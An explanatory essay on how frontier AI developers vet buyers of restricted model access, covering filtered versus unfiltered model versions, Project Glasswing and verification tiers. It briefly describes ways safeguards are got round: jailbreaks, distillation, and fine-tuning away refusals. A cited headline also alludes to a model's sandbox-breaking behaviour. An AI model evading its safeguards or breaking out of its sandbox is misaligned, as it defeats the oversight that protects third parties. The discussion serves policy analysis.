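# Choosing and Vetting Buyers of Frontier AI Model Access

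## What does it mean to license access to a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A small number of companies build these models and sell access to them. A customer sends in text, the model writes an answer or carries out a task on a computer, and the company charges for the text that goes in and comes out. Most models require only an account and a means of payment. Companies offer a few models, or versions of them with fewer safeguards (the refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that block or detect harmful use), only through restricted access, which means they sell only to buyers they have approved.

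Developers restrict access because the strongest models have dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both attack and protection. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software could help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. Someone therefore has to decide who gets access, which raises three questions. How do developers choose their buyers? Would selling to the highest bidder, the usual way to allocate a scarce good, lead to bad choices here? And what does the possibility of misuse change, when most of the people it would hurt are neither buyers nor sellers?

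### Use of a model, or a copy of it

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. In *Structured Access* (2022), the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can therefore let customers use the model without giving them the weights. Buyers of restricted access normally get this kind of use, through a website or an API (a channel through which the customer's own software sends requests), while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner.

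The difference between selling access through an interface and handing over the weights matters most for what the seller can see. Every request to an interface passes through the seller's systems, which can log it, filter it and compare it with the same customer's earlier requests. A seller that has handed over the weights has no direct way to monitor their use. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

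Sellers give up some of that view in negotiations. Companies with confidential data often insist that the developer store nothing, and Anthropic has built a system for them that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. The system was in private beta in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Resellers can also limit what the developer sees. According to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, did not support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic offered its cybersecurity programme there only to customers who already had an exemption from data retention. Even a full log mostly covers requests and answers rather than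 what customers do with the answers. For example, a tester can ask for a working attack on a program her employer owns and then run it against a stranger's copy of the same program.

An interface also lets the seller change the product after the sale. It can tighten a filter, cap the number of queries or rewrite the rules, for one customer or for all of them. Anthropic reworked the biology filters on its Claude Fable 5 model after launch, and its September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reported that they now fired 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. If the buyer has a copy of the weights, the buyer controls the changes and can remove the developer's refusals by training the model a little further. Technical defences exist, such as encrypting the weights or building a model that breaks when someone alters it, but Shevlane thought it would be difficult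 to control software on other people's machines.

A developer that provides access through an interface can also withdraw it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, after their June launch and later restored it, and nobody had a copy to use in the meantime. A developer that has distributed weights can try licence keys that expire, but these are less secure, and it cannot recall a file that someone has already copied and passed on. Even with an interface, a buyer who loses access keeps every answer it has already received.

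Shevlane thought a developer could not share enough information for the good uses of a model while holding back what people would need for the harmful ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to produce text. Users could not generate anything without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for any purpose.

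Distillation blurs the line between using a model and copying it. Someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which can reproduce much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. According to Help Net Security, the company also says its newest techniques cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, which would still let some copying through.

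### History: structured access

Shevlane named the practice structured access and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents both harmful use and attempts to get round the controls by modifying or reproducing the system. His early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the company offered to approved users through an interface. OpenAI permitted some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the doubtful ones case by case. Debate until then had been about which research results to publish, and Shevlane wanted to shift it to how to arrange access. He also addressed the objection that the scheme concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone the software does not give anyone a say over how others use it. This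 is a fair reply to people who want open release, but a weaker one to people who distrust the companies, at least until an outside body actually sets the rules.

### One model, two versions

Because an interface separates the model from the filters around it, a developer can sell the same model in two configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026, as configurations with identical weights. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but Mythos is available only to vetted organisations and individuals, and at its release was limited to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had been more cautious in April, when it offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing.

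The cybersecurity filter on Fable works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked customer gets an answer from an older, weaker model instead of a refusal (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5 for biology). The filter fired so consistently in testing that Anthropic put Fable's ability on cyber tasks at nearly the level of Opus 4.8.

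Fable's customers may still search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. The filters redirect requests to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) or carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system to find its weak points). They also redirect requests to search compiled programs for vulnerabilities, a technique Anthropic considers more common among attackers.

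One of Anthropic's tests gives a sense of how much ability approved buyers get without the filters, and why Anthropic would rather not sell it to everyone. The model received records of crashes in an old version of Firefox and had to build a working exploit. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, so the figure is not a count of attacks that would work on an ordinary computer.

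An approved buyer gets a model with only some of its filters relaxed. One programme relaxes the biology filters for life scientists and leaves all the others in place. Another relaxes the cyber filters for security professionals, and since October 2026 it has had several access tiers with different eligibility rules. A developer can also sell some of a model's benefit without selling direct access to it. For example, Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

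The split disadvantages people who have done nothing wrong. Fable's filters block some harmless requests, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The company moves the boundary as its filters improve. The successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 with the same division, and Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks on Fable in the company's early testing.

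Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, vetting Mythos buyers restricts access to its abilities only as long as Fable's safeguards hold. A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, would give an anonymous Fable customer nearly the same abilities as a vetted Mythos customer. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 and described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

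Price has almost no effect on which version a buyer can get. In June Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Both versions in the November pair cost $8 and $40. A company that wants Mythos has to qualify for it and cannot get it by offering more money.

### The economic terms

Due diligence means a seller's checks on a buyer's identity, purpose, competence and security, before and during a sale. For example, a landlord does due diligence by asking a prospective tenant for payslips and calling their previous landlord.

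Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay. A hiker who has run out of water may be willing to pay ten times the shop price for a bottle. Willingness to pay measures how much someone wants a thing, but a seller can infer little from it about what they want it for. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected determined attempts to get round the safeguards because the model's abilities are valuable to people who could profit from cyberattacks. Whether such people would outbid hospitals and software firms is harder to judge, and depends on how many of them there are and how much they can spend.

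Adverse selection occurs when the terms of an offer attract a worse mix of buyers because the seller cannot tell which buyers are bad. If an insurer sells dental cover to everyone at one price, people who already have toothache are more likely to buy it than people with good teeth. A developer could produce the same effect, even without holding an auction, if a high fee or a long application discourages a small hospital but not a criminal group that expects a large return.

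Moral hazard arises after the deal, when the buyer behaves worse because the seller cannot fully observe or punish its conduct. A driver who was a good risk when he signed may take less care of a hire car once he has full damage cover. Similarly, a security firm might pass every check in March and by June be testing systems without their owners' consent. The interface is mainly a remedy for moral hazard, since it lets the seller watch conduct and cut off access. It helps much less when a buyer first applies, because the buyer has no record of use.

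An externality is a gain or loss that a sale causes to someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. If a bar sells drinks until three in the morning, the bar and its customers are content, but the noise keeps the family upstairs awake. Similarly, if a buyer uses a model to break into a clinic, the clinic is harmed even though the contract may have fully satisfied both the developer and the buyer.

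Diversion means that access granted to an approved buyer passes to someone who was not approved. A patient who gives his prescription painkillers to a cousin has diverted them, even if the pharmacist checked the prescription carefully and the patient only meant to be kind.

### Intent, competence and security

An honest buyer can still be a poor one to trust with a frontier model, so a seller needs to assess intent, competence and security separately. Intent is what the buyer means to do with the model. Competence is whether it can do that without causing an accident, and security is whether it can keep other people from using its access. Buyers are often strong in one and weak in another. A university laboratory may have good aims and excellent staff but leave its access keys on a shared machine. A small firm may guard its keys well but, through inexperience, crash a live system it was trying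 to test. A criminal gang may be highly skilled and very good at keeping outsiders away from its tools, but both qualities make it more dangerous, so competence and security cannot make up for doubtful intent.

Intent, competence and security also call for different evidence. In the later edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants prove their identity and describe their security work, which bears on intent. Some applicants to the more permissive tiers can show competence with professional certificates or a past test report. Organisations attest to security measures such as multi-factor login. Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, because a business registration or passport identifies the applicant, but its purposes must still be inferred. Attestations are also limited because they rely on the buyer's word.

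A well-meaning, skilful company with good security may still operate under a government that can order it to hand over access. When deciding on applications, Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to give up access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that the capabilities will be passed on or used for another purpose.

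## Who was chosen first, and on what grounds?

OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale in June 2020 (Fortune, 2020) and approved customers one at a time. Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before it could go live. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and what the customer planned to do about misuse, so OpenAI was judging the product at least as much as the company behind it. Reviewers were warier of open-ended products. A website that writes unlimited text on any subject is much more useful to a propagandist than a tool that drafts short replies for a person to check.

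Microsoft got access differently, through a license. On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) said that day only that it had agreed to license the model for Microsoft's own products and services, and did not use the word "exclusively". Both companies said that OpenAI would continue to offer GPT-3 through its API, so Microsoft cannot have been the only buyer. Neither explained what the exclusivity covered, said whether Microsoft received a copy of the weights, or mentioned a review or competing bids. Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and hosted the supercomputer that trained the model.

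In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served, after about 17 months. It credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. It still reviewed products before launch.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, saying it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. Unlike OpenAI, which had reviewed products, Anthropic picked organisations. Its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.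 They were to search their own programs and open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) for flaws, and fix them before attackers had an equally good model.

The partners paid nothing at first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations shared them equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, all participants would pay the same price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Mythos 5 in June.

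On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. In April it had described only loosely what its partners had in common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) specifies that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access.

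This criterion ranks buyers by the harm that protecting them would prevent, which can be very different from what they would pay. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the example of wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker put up a perfect imitation of a bank's website. The victims would have been bank customers who had never heard of wolfSSL. In an auction for access, wolfSSL's maintainers would bid from their own budget, which has little to do with what those customers stand to lose. A hedge fund might bid far more to protect a trading program that nobody else runs, and it would then get access before wolfSSL, although Anthropic's criterion would put wolfSSL first.

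However, Anthropic's stated criterion covers the size of a possible attack and leaves out how much access lowers its probability. The benefit to the public depends on both. Suppose a breach at a large technology firm would hurt 100 million people, and access cuts its probability from 5% to 4%. That spares a million people on average. If a breach at a regional water company would hurt 10 million people, and access cuts its probability from 30% to 10%, that spares two million. Access could lower the probability less at the large firm because it may have hundreds of security staff who would have found many of the flaws anyway.

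The 100 million figure is also more a description of the partners than a rule for admission. It is Anthropic's own estimate, it applies to "most" partners, and the announcement did not explain how Anthropic calculated it, so an organisation could not use it to check whether it qualified. The only application route in the April announcement for Mythos Preview itself was for maintainers of open-source software.

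### What the partners found

After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

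These figures come from the seller and its partners, and outsiders can check few of them because the industry customarily keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days while its owner repairs it. More is public about Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious bugs, and the maintainers had patched 75.

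Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic by then claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger showed only 202 fixed, less than half the 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so has some interest in the comparison, but he drew these figures from Anthropic's own records. The ledger appears to cover the open-source scan, so it offers little evidence of what Cloudflare or Microsoft fixed in their own code.

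The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. That objection is reasonable. His claim about the model is harder to accept, since the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, checked one of the findings Anthropic had highlighted. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison, a developer outside the programme, traced a recent fix in the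 public code and found that the lines around it were that old. He thought the warnings would build buzz for Anthropic, but that the caution was justified.

The slow repairs matter in deciding who should get access, because finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. Some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Business customers using Claude Security, with a weaker model, did better, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said this was largely because they were fixing their own code. A seller that cares only about safety therefore has some reason to prefer large companies with engineers to spare. Volunteer projects may need money and reviewers more than the model.

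### Safety or good business?

Large companies are also the customers that a seller would want to please. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were distributors as well as partners, since participants could buy Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Those three companies and NVIDIA had all announced investments in Anthropic before the launch, so at least four of the eleven named partners had a financial tie to the company that selected them. Anthropic did not say how much any partner was already spending on Claude, so nobody can tell from the list whether big customers were chosen first.

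Selection probably gave the security companies in particular a valuable commercial advantage, whatever the reason for choosing them, because they got a free head start with the model. Shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% when Fortune revealed the model's existence in March, because investors feared that AI would replace their products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners about two weeks later. The other five, including Zscaler and Okta, were not among the named partners.

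None of this shows that Anthropic chose its partners for money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, so it would be strange to leave them off any list of organisations whose failure would hurt 100 million people. OpenAI's choices offer a partial check on Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after Glasswing began, named 17 organisations that had joined OpenAI's own programme. Five were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The overlap suggests that these five have something to recommend them besides a tie to Anthropic. But it is weak evidence that commercial motives played no part, because Anthropic and OpenAI both want banks and technology firms as customers.

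The free credits are just as ambiguous. Anthropic gave up short-term revenue by offering them, but software companies also use free trials to win large accounts. The inclusion of the Linux Foundation and the donations to open-source groups fit a safety motive better. A case where the two motives conflict would settle the matter, such as a big spender that Anthropic turned away because little depended on its code, or a poor but essential supplier that it admitted ahead of a big spender. Outsiders cannot look for such cases because more than 40 of the first participants are unnamed. The list seems close to what either a safety criterion or a sales department would produce, and the two would differ mainly in which smaller organisations they chose.

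### How OpenAI and Google began

OpenAI objected to picking defenders at all. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work and fewer refusals. The model can, for example, analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred to verify identities and apply objective criteria, increasingly by automatic means, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) noted that an individual could start with a photograph of a government-issued identity document.

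In practice OpenAI also chose who got GPT-5.4-Cyber first. Customers who passed its identity check got existing models with fewer interruptions, but GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Most of the 17 names that OpenAI published two days later were large banks and technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in what other customers could use than in how they chose the first ones. GPT-5.4 itself was already on sale, so a rejected applicant missed out on the extra training and looser refusals, while a company outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all, even for work unrelated to security. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's sum, and gave the first of them to specialist firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits.

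Google started with small specialised models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would offer 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners. Its successor went to members of the Fairwind Program, which Google launched on 2 September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google put three groups first: governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and makers of software on which millions of others depend. This is close to Anthropic's criterion, but without a number. The commercial link is easier to see at Google than at Anthropic, because organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page directs those without one to instructions for becoming a Cloud customer.

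With Gemini 4 Argon, Google applied the same approach to a general-purpose frontier model, but only briefly. Google gave Fairwind's defenders access on 30 September (Search Engine Journal, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers*) and opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same order, to defenders in late October and to paying customers from 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

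A 13-day head start raises little complaint about exclusion, but it may be too short to help defenders much. Anthropic found that serious bugs found with Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and users then have to install the patch. A Fairwind partner that found a flaw on its first day with Argon might still have been repairing it when the public got the model. How much that matters depends on what the public version will help an attacker do. Google says its repair tool, CodeMender, writes and tests a fix in minutes, which would speed up the repair but help less with getting the fix onto other people's machines.

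### The complaint of exclusion

Every organisation named at Glasswing's launch was American, and most were very large. Anton Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written before the June expansion, described security start-ups and allied governments checking the list and finding they were not on it. Leicht did not think Anthropic had acted in bad faith, but he expected selective access to become normal, for three reasons that reinforce one another.

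His first reason for staggering access is security. A developer will give a dangerous new model to defenders first, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone only when the model is no longer the best. Fear of distillation is another reason to limit early access, since a company struggles to recover its research costs if imitators can copy a model within six months.

Leicht's next reason is the shortage of computing power. A company that sells ordinary software can supply one more customer at almost no cost, so it wants every market it can reach. Each extra user of a frontier model occupies scarce chips that could serve somebody else, so a small country or start-up cannot count on being wanted as a customer. Leicht argues that falling prices do not help much, because they make last year's model cheap while companies and defenders need the current one. He adds that Anthropic was particularly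 short of chips. If so, a short partner list in April suited Anthropic's limited computing capacity as well as its caution.

Finally, he expected the US government to formally help decide who gets access and then to use that power for other ends, for instance as leverage in trade talks. He feared a loss of innovation at home and a divide between countries with frontier AI and those without it. His remedies include more data centres, and deals in which allied countries offer American companies cheap energy in return for guaranteed access.

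The developers have answered parts of this. Anthropic agreed that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and promised to reach more countries. It said it could not open the model to everyone because no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. In the meantime it offered products built on its public models. Google likewise lets any Cloud customer use CodeMender with publicly available models. The choice of partners is also an implicit answer, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, a clinic in Portugal that runs their software gets the repair without applying for access.

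That is a good answer for the clinic, at least for software it shares with others and keeps up to date. It doesn't help a start-up that wanted to build a product on the model and now competes with a launch partner that can. The June expansion partly addressed the complaint about geography, but a threshold anywhere near 100 million people inherently disadvantages small countries. An electricity grid operator in a country of five million would fall far short of it even if its failure blacked out the whole country.

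Events since then have partly borne out Leicht's expectations. He expected ordinary customers to wait a few months for a new model. Google released Argon to them after 13 days, and Anthropic put a filtered model of the Mythos class on general sale in June. But the strongest cyber abilities still require approval, and Mythos 5.1 went at first only to American organisations. Smaller security teams gained a formal route to access on 6 October, when Anthropic opened the new tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and announced that it would move Glasswing's existing members into one of them.

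## What must an applicant prove?

Since 6 October 2026, a security team that wants the strongest version of Claude has been able to apply for it instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three access tiers, and the riskier the permitted work, the more an applicant has to prove. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and carrying out authorised penetration tests, also called red teaming. Specialized Access is for teams that attack power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that move money between banks, again with permission. Anthropic sets these entry rules:

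| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show | Security controls they must attest to | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of their security work | For organisations: multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations only | The same, plus evidence of a record in security testing | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; devices the organisation controls; outbound network controls; background checks | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
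| Specialized | Organisations only | Authority to test critical systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access does not allow | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | None; the US government takes part in every review |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password. Ordinary multi-factor login can use a code sent by text message, but a fake login page can trick a user into entering it. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, work only on the genuine site. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a login, and anyone who copies it can use the account until the key expires. If a customer replaces its keys every week, a stolen key works for a week at most.

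From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's existing systems and receives a short-lived credential. The published rules for the higher tiers conflict on API keys. Red Team applicants attest that they replace their keys weekly, but the setup instructions for Anthropic's developer console require them to turn keys off.

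Defense Access is fairly easy to get. A bug hunter who works alone can apply with a paid plan, a passport, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her work. If Anthropic approves her, she can use Mythos 5.1 with some of its cyber filters relaxed.

### A small firm applies for Red Team Access

Calder Row is an invented penetration-testing company in Leeds, with four testers and an office manager, that serves local hospitals and retailers. One of its directors applies through the company's Claude Enterprise account, which she administers. Anthropic does not offer this tier of access on its smaller Team plan. She gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and has her passport ready. She also describes what the team does and how it will use Claude, and attests to the six security controls.

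Next she has to show the firm's record. For a testing firm, one strong piece of evidence is enough. It can be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or the authority to assign CVE numbers.

Calder Row has none of these, so it must supply everything Anthropic asks of smaller firms. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic may still turn down a firm that supplies the whole list.

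| What Calder Row supplies | What it mainly tests | How Anthropic could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Director's passport, possibly with a selfie | Identity | Examine the document and compare the face |
| Company name, address, registration number and age | Identity | Look up the business register |
| Public description of its services | Intent, weakly | Read it, though the firm may have written it |
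| Two testers' certificates | Competence | Look them up in the issuer's directory |
| Redacted report, statement of work or client reference | Competence, and intent to some extent | Contact the client, if the document names one |
| Description of its work and planned use | Intent | Mostly the applicant's word |
| Six security controls | Security | Mostly the applicant's word |

The last entry says "mostly" because Anthropic's developer console keeps a customer's workspace inactive until certain settings, including the one for API keys, are correct. But no setting can show that Calder Row ran background checks on its staff.

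Vetting is still weakest at establishing intent. A talented criminal can pass an exam in offensive security, or earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw and keeping the next for himself. Someone setting up a fake testing firm would have to register it, wait a year, find two certified testers and produce a convincing record of work. That would deter an opportunist, but a criminal group with money could avoid the wait by buying an existing company.

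An in-house red team must instead prove that its employer has a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for reported flaws for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic requires the same confirmation from government red teams but, oddly, does not list it in the evidence for testing firms, even though they attack other people's systems.

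The omission matters less at first, because the first approval covers only Calder Row's own systems. To use Claude for clients, which is its whole business, the firm must then apply again. It registers each service separately, explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a company officer to sign off. Clients may receive only finished work that Calder Row's staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to answer these applications in about a week, so the firm could be using Claude on a hospital's systems within a month if the queue is short. While it waits, it can have Defense Access if it qualifies. If Anthropic refuses it the higher tier, it can reapply after seven days.

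### How OpenAI's checks differ

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier is for defensive work and its Red tier also covers authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says it evaluates identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It also says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

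OpenAI said in April that it preferred objective criteria, but the quoted factor requires judgement about how much an applicant could strengthen the ecosystem. That judgement is likely to favour well-known companies, as Project Glasswing did. OpenAI also tells Calder Row less about what to prepare. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work, and for "verification or trust information", but it does not say which certificates or references would be enough.

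Organisations go through a check that OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* calls Know Your Business. Persona, an identity-verification company, contacts the applicant and collects the information, and OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability itself. A Red customer must also enforce single sign-on, which puts its staff's access under one company login. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key is of little use from anywhere else.

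OpenAI has stricter login rules for individuals than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. They must register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard. Nobody can copy the secret on this key to another device, so OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager in its place, and it checks the model of each key at registration.

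From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most powerful and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models*. It then announced a 1 September deadline for hardware keys. OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help page.

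An individual can start the identity check only after setting up the key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks (verification of who a customer is and what they intend to do, a practice taken from banking) and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The ID check ties a person to an account, while the key keeps other people out of it. OpenAI can verify the key directly, so it is better evidence of security than an attestation. But the owner can still lend the key to a friend, or log in and let someone else use the keyboard. Honest users may also permanently lose their accounts if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key.

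In return for this extra effort, an individual gets less from OpenAI than from Anthropic. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply to individuals using the more capable GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in Defense Access. The two companies seem to have judged the risk from a lone, identified user quite differently, or to have different levels of confidence in the filters that remain.

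An identity check can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologised. It told the users to apply again but didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected. If an applicant fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or describe the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for impostors to learn what to fix, but also for honest applicants with a problem such as a blurred passport photo.

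### Access for biologists

Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover biological research, because both companies run separate checks for the life sciences. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biological research, to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Request access* sets out three principles for judging applicants. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have good governance, including a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also limit access to staff with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends.

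The attention to insiders makes sense in biology because a respected institute can pass every check on its identity and competence and still employ a scientist who wants to do harm. That scientist would know how to use the model's answers and might have a laboratory to use them in. But OpenAI learns about an institute's internal controls largely from the institute itself. The person who fills in the form certifies that the information is accurate and then completes a government ID check, which confirms who made the claims but doesn't verify them.

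OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model and requires a further review. An owner or administrator whom OpenAI has verified must accept the terms before anyone can start. Laboratories at American universities have a separate academic plan, for which the head of the laboratory must apply. OpenAI has another tier for vetted organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. It asks applicants about their organisation and proposed uses to screen out those without a legitimate scientific need.

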